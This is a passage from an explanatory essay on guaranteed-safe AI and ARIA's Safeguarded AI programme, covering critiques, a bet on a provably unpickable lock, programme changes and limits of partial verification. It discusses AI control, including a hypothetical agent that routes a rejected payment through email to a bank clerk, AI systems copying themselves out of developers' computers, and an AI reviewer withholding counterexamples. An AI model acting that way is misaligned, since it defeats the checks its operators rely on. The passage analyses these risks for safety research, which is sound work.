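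AI reviewers could speed this up, and their searches for counterexamples are useful even if nobody fully trusts the AI, because people can check each counterexample themselves. Relying on an AI's report that it found none is much riskier. The reviewer may share the author's blind spots, as drafts in different notations often did, or it may have its own reasons for withholding a counterexample. ARIA lists how much it can get from AI assistance as an open question, and says the answer depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are.

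## How much of AI's work the guarantees can cover

Specifications are easiest to get right in a narrow field that specialists understand well, such as the rules a firewall applies to incoming messages. But a narrower field leaves more of AI's work outside the guarantee. If nobody can write a safety specification for a chatbot, a company has to withdraw it or run it without a proof, and most companies will run it.

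### Where proponents expect guarantees to work

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes the approach for systems within a certain range of capability. The least capable systems in this range could greatly increase a malicious person's ability to cause large-scale harm. The range excludes systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A system within the range might copy itself out of its developer's computers or improve itself without supervision. Ammann wants to contain such a system and still get useful work from it, without necessarily changing its goals. The upper limit would be hard to apply, because developers would have to show that a system can't discover physics they don't know themselves.

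Ammann considers the approach best suited to fields that have solid science and no chaotic dynamics. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start soon lead to very different outcomes. Dalrymple used similar criteria in 2024 to choose test applications for ARIA, looking for problems that were difficult mainly because they had many moving parts, not because science or measurements were missing. Dalrymple's list of candidates still included weather prediction, a standard example of chaos. ARIA's 2026 thesis keeps weather on the list but says that scientific models may need to be checked for consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is a much weaker guarantee, because a consistent forecast can be wrong.

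Each application may be narrow, but Ammann expects many of them to add up to wide coverage. Teams could follow the same workflow each time and reuse a world model when a new AI system replaces an old one. But separate guarantees don't automatically combine. Suppose a grid controller's proof assumes that demand rises by at most 500 megawatts in a minute, and a logistics company has a proof that its AI planner keeps every lorry charged. When electricity gets cheap, the planner starts charging 10,000 lorries at 100 kilowatts each, which adds 1,000 megawatts at once. Both proofs are valid in their own models, but the grid controller's assumption is now false. Dalrymple wanted models that engineers could connect across fields, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in a grid model. Engineers would find the problem if they connected the grid and logistics models, but the combined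 model would no longer be narrow.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis also contains rough guesses about how much value guaranteed uses could provide, based on a simplified model of whether rival powers would agree to use the most advanced AI only with quantitative guarantees. In the model, this depends on how many years of research they would need and what share of the profit from unrestricted AI the guaranteed uses would bring in the meantime. Dalrymple guesses that people currently expect 30 years and 3%. After a successful programme, they might expect 13 years and 6%, while the true figures might be 10 years and 20%. These percentages are shares of profit, not of the tasks that suit the method. Even at 20%, a party that broke the agreement could earn up to five times as much as one that kept it.

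### Closed domains and open threats

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates rely on well-understood closed domains, which exclude natural language, to argue that guarantees are feasible, but argue that they are important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds acknowledges that different people often make the two arguments.

The examples of guaranteed-safe AI that look most feasible, such as a DNA synthesiser that compares each order with an approved list, are much more modest than the claims made for its importance. Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Tegmark bases his argument on the threat of a superintelligent adversary that hacks nuclear codes or designs a pandemic. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed-safe AI is necessary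 and that the main alternatives are inadequate.

A proof in a closed domain can still protect against an open-ended threat if the threat has to pass through that domain. Someone who wants to build an artificial virus needs DNA, so a check on every synthesiser would restrict even an attacker whose plans nobody can predict. Persuasion has no such bottleneck, because an AI can reach people through anything that carries words. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint therefore weakens claims about manipulation more than it weakens claims about DNA synthesis, although the argument about DNA holds only if every synthesiser has the check.

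In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model and a specification haven't solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking whether each item would be a problem. Verification needs much the same list, and Omohundro agrees that a security proof requires a model of the attacker, so they disagree mainly about what to do next. If listing 50 threats to a laboratory takes a month and proving that one of them can't happen takes another, the proof is worth the effort only if that threat is unusually serious.

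In the comments on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a 2024 post by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, Hatfield-Dodds also asks proponents to write a world model and specification for a biology laboratory. These must block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for work on spreading genetic changes through wild populations. Forbidding dangerous techniques would probably block some of that research, but a rule that permits them would need to identify which uses are safe.

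Some of AI's work would remain outside any guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit programs at some tasks, so people will still need a way to handle its risks. Restricting AI to answering questions wouldn't be a stable solution, because a user could repeatedly ask for the best next action and have a robot carry it out. In the comments on the 2024 post, Omohundro says that an AI that can't prove its plan safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another commenter replies that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use is almost certain to be "cripplingly uncompetitive". The rule is reasonable, but it protects people only where somebody enforces it, and companies that expect to lose business will resist it.

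Omohundro mainly replies to Hatfield-Dodds with the argument from the paper with Tegmark that powerful AI will exploit whatever lacks a proof. In another comment, Omohundro calls the approach "not optional" because complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. Omohundro also cites Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof.

The theorem guarantees only that, in first-order logic, any statement true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. A lock might resist every tool that could really exist, but if the axioms also allow an impossible tool that would open it, they can't be used to prove the lock safe. Even when a proof exists, people may be unable to find it. Omohundro is still right that engineers who can't explain why a complex system is safe have little reason to trust it against a capable attacker. But this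 argument is about the importance of proof, and it doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about feasibility.

### A bet on an unpickable lock

Among the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would attempt this or that the attempt would fail, calling the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

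- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design, if the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three matching locks exist.
- If the locks exist, Hatfield-Dodds wins if an expert picks one. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts have failed by the end of 2027.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, both give half their stakes to charity.

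The design must also allow at least 1,000 different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study the design beforehand.

The first deadline has not passed, so the bet remains open. In a later comment, Goldhaber did not concede but put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. If the charity outcome is ignored, Goldhaber's side breaks even at about a 9% chance of winning.

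If nobody builds the lock, Hatfield-Dodds will win, but that will mainly show that nobody tried. A serious attempt would be more informative because it would require a definition of picking. One commenter asks whether the definition would include an electronic key that can change its shape and sense pressure inside the lock. Omohundro proposes changing the design instead of listing tools. In ordinary locks, the parts that sense the key's shape also check whether it is correct, and lockpickers exploit this. If a separate, isolated part did the checking, a lockpicker could learn nothing about the correct shape by putting a tool in the keyhole.

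That proof could still leave a specification gap. A shape-changing key could try every possible shape, and if there were 1,000 shapes and each took ten seconds, it would open the lock in under three hours. To prevent this, the designers would need far more possible shapes or a long delay after each failed attempt, and they would add these only if their specification covered guessing as well as picking.

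### ARIA's programme as a test

Hatfield-Dodds has also called guaranteed-safe AI "vaporware", a product that people promote before it exists. A commenter on Ammann's post replied that the label was unfair so soon after the first papers, and that projects funded by ARIA and others should serve as tests. ARIA has since changed its plans substantially.

| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
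|---|---|---|
| Tools for modelling and proof | Build shared languages and software for models, specifications and proofs | ARIA has expanded this part, which includes 22 theory projects |
| Machine learning | Give one organisation £18 million to adapt AI for the gatekeeper workflow | ARIA cancelled this part in November 2025 |
| Applications | Fund two to four full teams in fields such as energy or telecommunications | ARIA dropped the second phase for physical systems and put cybersecurity first |
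| Influence | Build a consensus that would support international agreement on gatekeepers | ARIA considers a timely consensus "less likely" and aims to make society more resilient |

ARIA is backing the programme with £59 million. Dalrymple's 2024 plan was to show that AI with a gatekeeper could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field where deploying it fully would be worth billions of pounds.

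Under ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, the machine-learning team would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. In an ARIA interview, Dalrymple said the selection would more likely than not have ended with no successful team, because general AI progress had made a specialised team much less valuable.

The physical applications projects were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA says it dropped their second phase because rapid progress has falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can serve beneficial or harmful purposes. If anyone can use such a system without a gatekeeper, showing that it also works with one does much less to reduce the danger. Dalrymple's other reasons for turning to software were that projects there produce feedback sooner and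 that AI is making sophisticated cyberattacks available to more people.

ARIA's turn to software is weak evidence that guaranteed-safe AI can't work for physical systems. Critics could infer that ARIA found those systems too hard to model, which would fit Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's arguments, but ARIA doesn't say this. The first-phase projects on physical systems will run to completion, and the 2026 thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. However, ARIA has given up, for now, the test that could have shown whether the physical applications can work.

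Results so far are preliminary. The first phase of applications had an initial budget of £5.4 million, according to Funds for Companies' *ARIA Funding Call for Safeguarded AI (United Kingdom)*. One of its projects, SAILS, studies medicine supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. This groundwork is necessary, but it doesn't show that a gatekeeper can run a supply chain. ARIA's programme page gives no figures for improvements in cost, reliability or safety from any project.

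The next evidence will probably come from cybersecurity. ARIA opened a rolling call in September 2026 for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated threats and assumptions. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each system. Applicants to the first round are due to hear by 30 November 2026, though ARIA may fund none of them. It has yet to announce the winners of an earlier cybersecurity call. The programme ends in December 2027, so a team that started in December 2026 would have time for about seven cycles.

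### When only some channels are verified

Suppose an attacker, either a person or an AI, wants to shut down a waterworks. Exploiting a flaw in the firewall would cost £50,000, tricking an employee into revealing a password £20,000, and bribing an engineer £200,000. The attacker will choose the password. If the company installs a firewall with a perfect proof, the cheapest attack still costs £20,000. If it instead gives staff physical security keys, which make stolen passwords useless, the cheapest attack costs £50,000. With both measures, it costs £200,000. The proof alone doesn't raise the cost of the cheapest attack, but once staff have security keys, it raises that cost from £50,000 to £200,000.

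This is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy, but here the attacker doesn't need a gap in the firewall's specification. Even if the proof covers the firewall completely, an attack that bypasses the firewall can succeed.

Partial coverage works better against accidents than against attacks. If a waterworks has ten similar components that each fail once every ten years, it has one failure a year on average. Proofs that prevent failures in five of them would halve that rate. The same proofs may not help at all against an attacker who can try all ten components.

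An AI that is only trying to finish a task can also move to an unverified channel. For example, a company might require its AI agent to make every payment through a gatekeeper with a proved limit of £10,000. The agent also has an email account. When the gatekeeper rejects a payment of £15,000, as its proof guarantees, the agent emails the bank and asks a clerk to make the payment instead.

The share of actions that a guarantee covers is therefore a poor measure of protection. Even if 99% of the agent's actions went through the gatekeeper, the agent could still get around the payment limit by email. But a very narrow guarantee can be enough to prevent one kind of harm if it covers every route to that harm. For example, the bank could refuse any payment from the company that lacked the gatekeeper's digital signature. The agent could then no longer use email to get around the limit, provided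 that no other route to the company's money remained open.

### Hardening systems that an AI might attack

The bank's rule works even if the AI has no guarantee of its own. A proof about a firewall or payment system can cover every message it receives, whoever or whatever sends it. Engineers don't need to know the AI's goals or persuade its developer to use a gatekeeper. This matters most for openly available models, which anyone can modify. Omohundro says alignment and red-teaming do nothing to address the risks from these models.

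In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple said his leading idea for ARIA's first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. It would protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose data once travelled through dedicated wires. The firewall's specification is narrow, and the HACMS helicopter has shown that verified components can withstand a determined red team.

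Progress has been slower than some proponents hoped. In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro described a positive scenario in which an open AI model would start producing verified replacements for existing software in 2025, and the world's software vulnerabilities would quickly disappear. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies shut down websites in October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A verified firewall might not have helped, because a public website has to accept requests from strangers, and a harmful request can look like an ordinary one.

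Governments are also hardening systems without using proofs. Two British pilot projects helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This protects software already in use, but nobody knows how many flaws remain. Suppose a system had 1,100 flaws and its owners fixed 1,000. If an attacker's AI has an independent 5% chance of finding each of the other 100, it has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

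Ammann argues that AI tools for finding bugs help attackers as much as defenders, whereas verified software could end the competition between them. The argument is strong for flaws that would violate a proved property, because the proof shows there are none to find. But attackers and defenders would still compete over everything the proof leaves out, including the people who use the software. In Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), James Mackay, who runs the security training company MetaCompliance, says that many cyberattacks start with human error. His company benefits from this view, but human error does matter in the waterworks example, where an employee who gives away a password can make a verified firewall irrelevant.

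Another commenter on Ammann's post says that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda. Others reply that it would also make powerful AI models harder to steal from their developers. Both points seem right. Better security can limit what an AI achieves by breaking into systems, but not what it does with access that people have given it. For example, a hospital's AI that is authorized to order medicines can order the wrong ones without breaking into anything.
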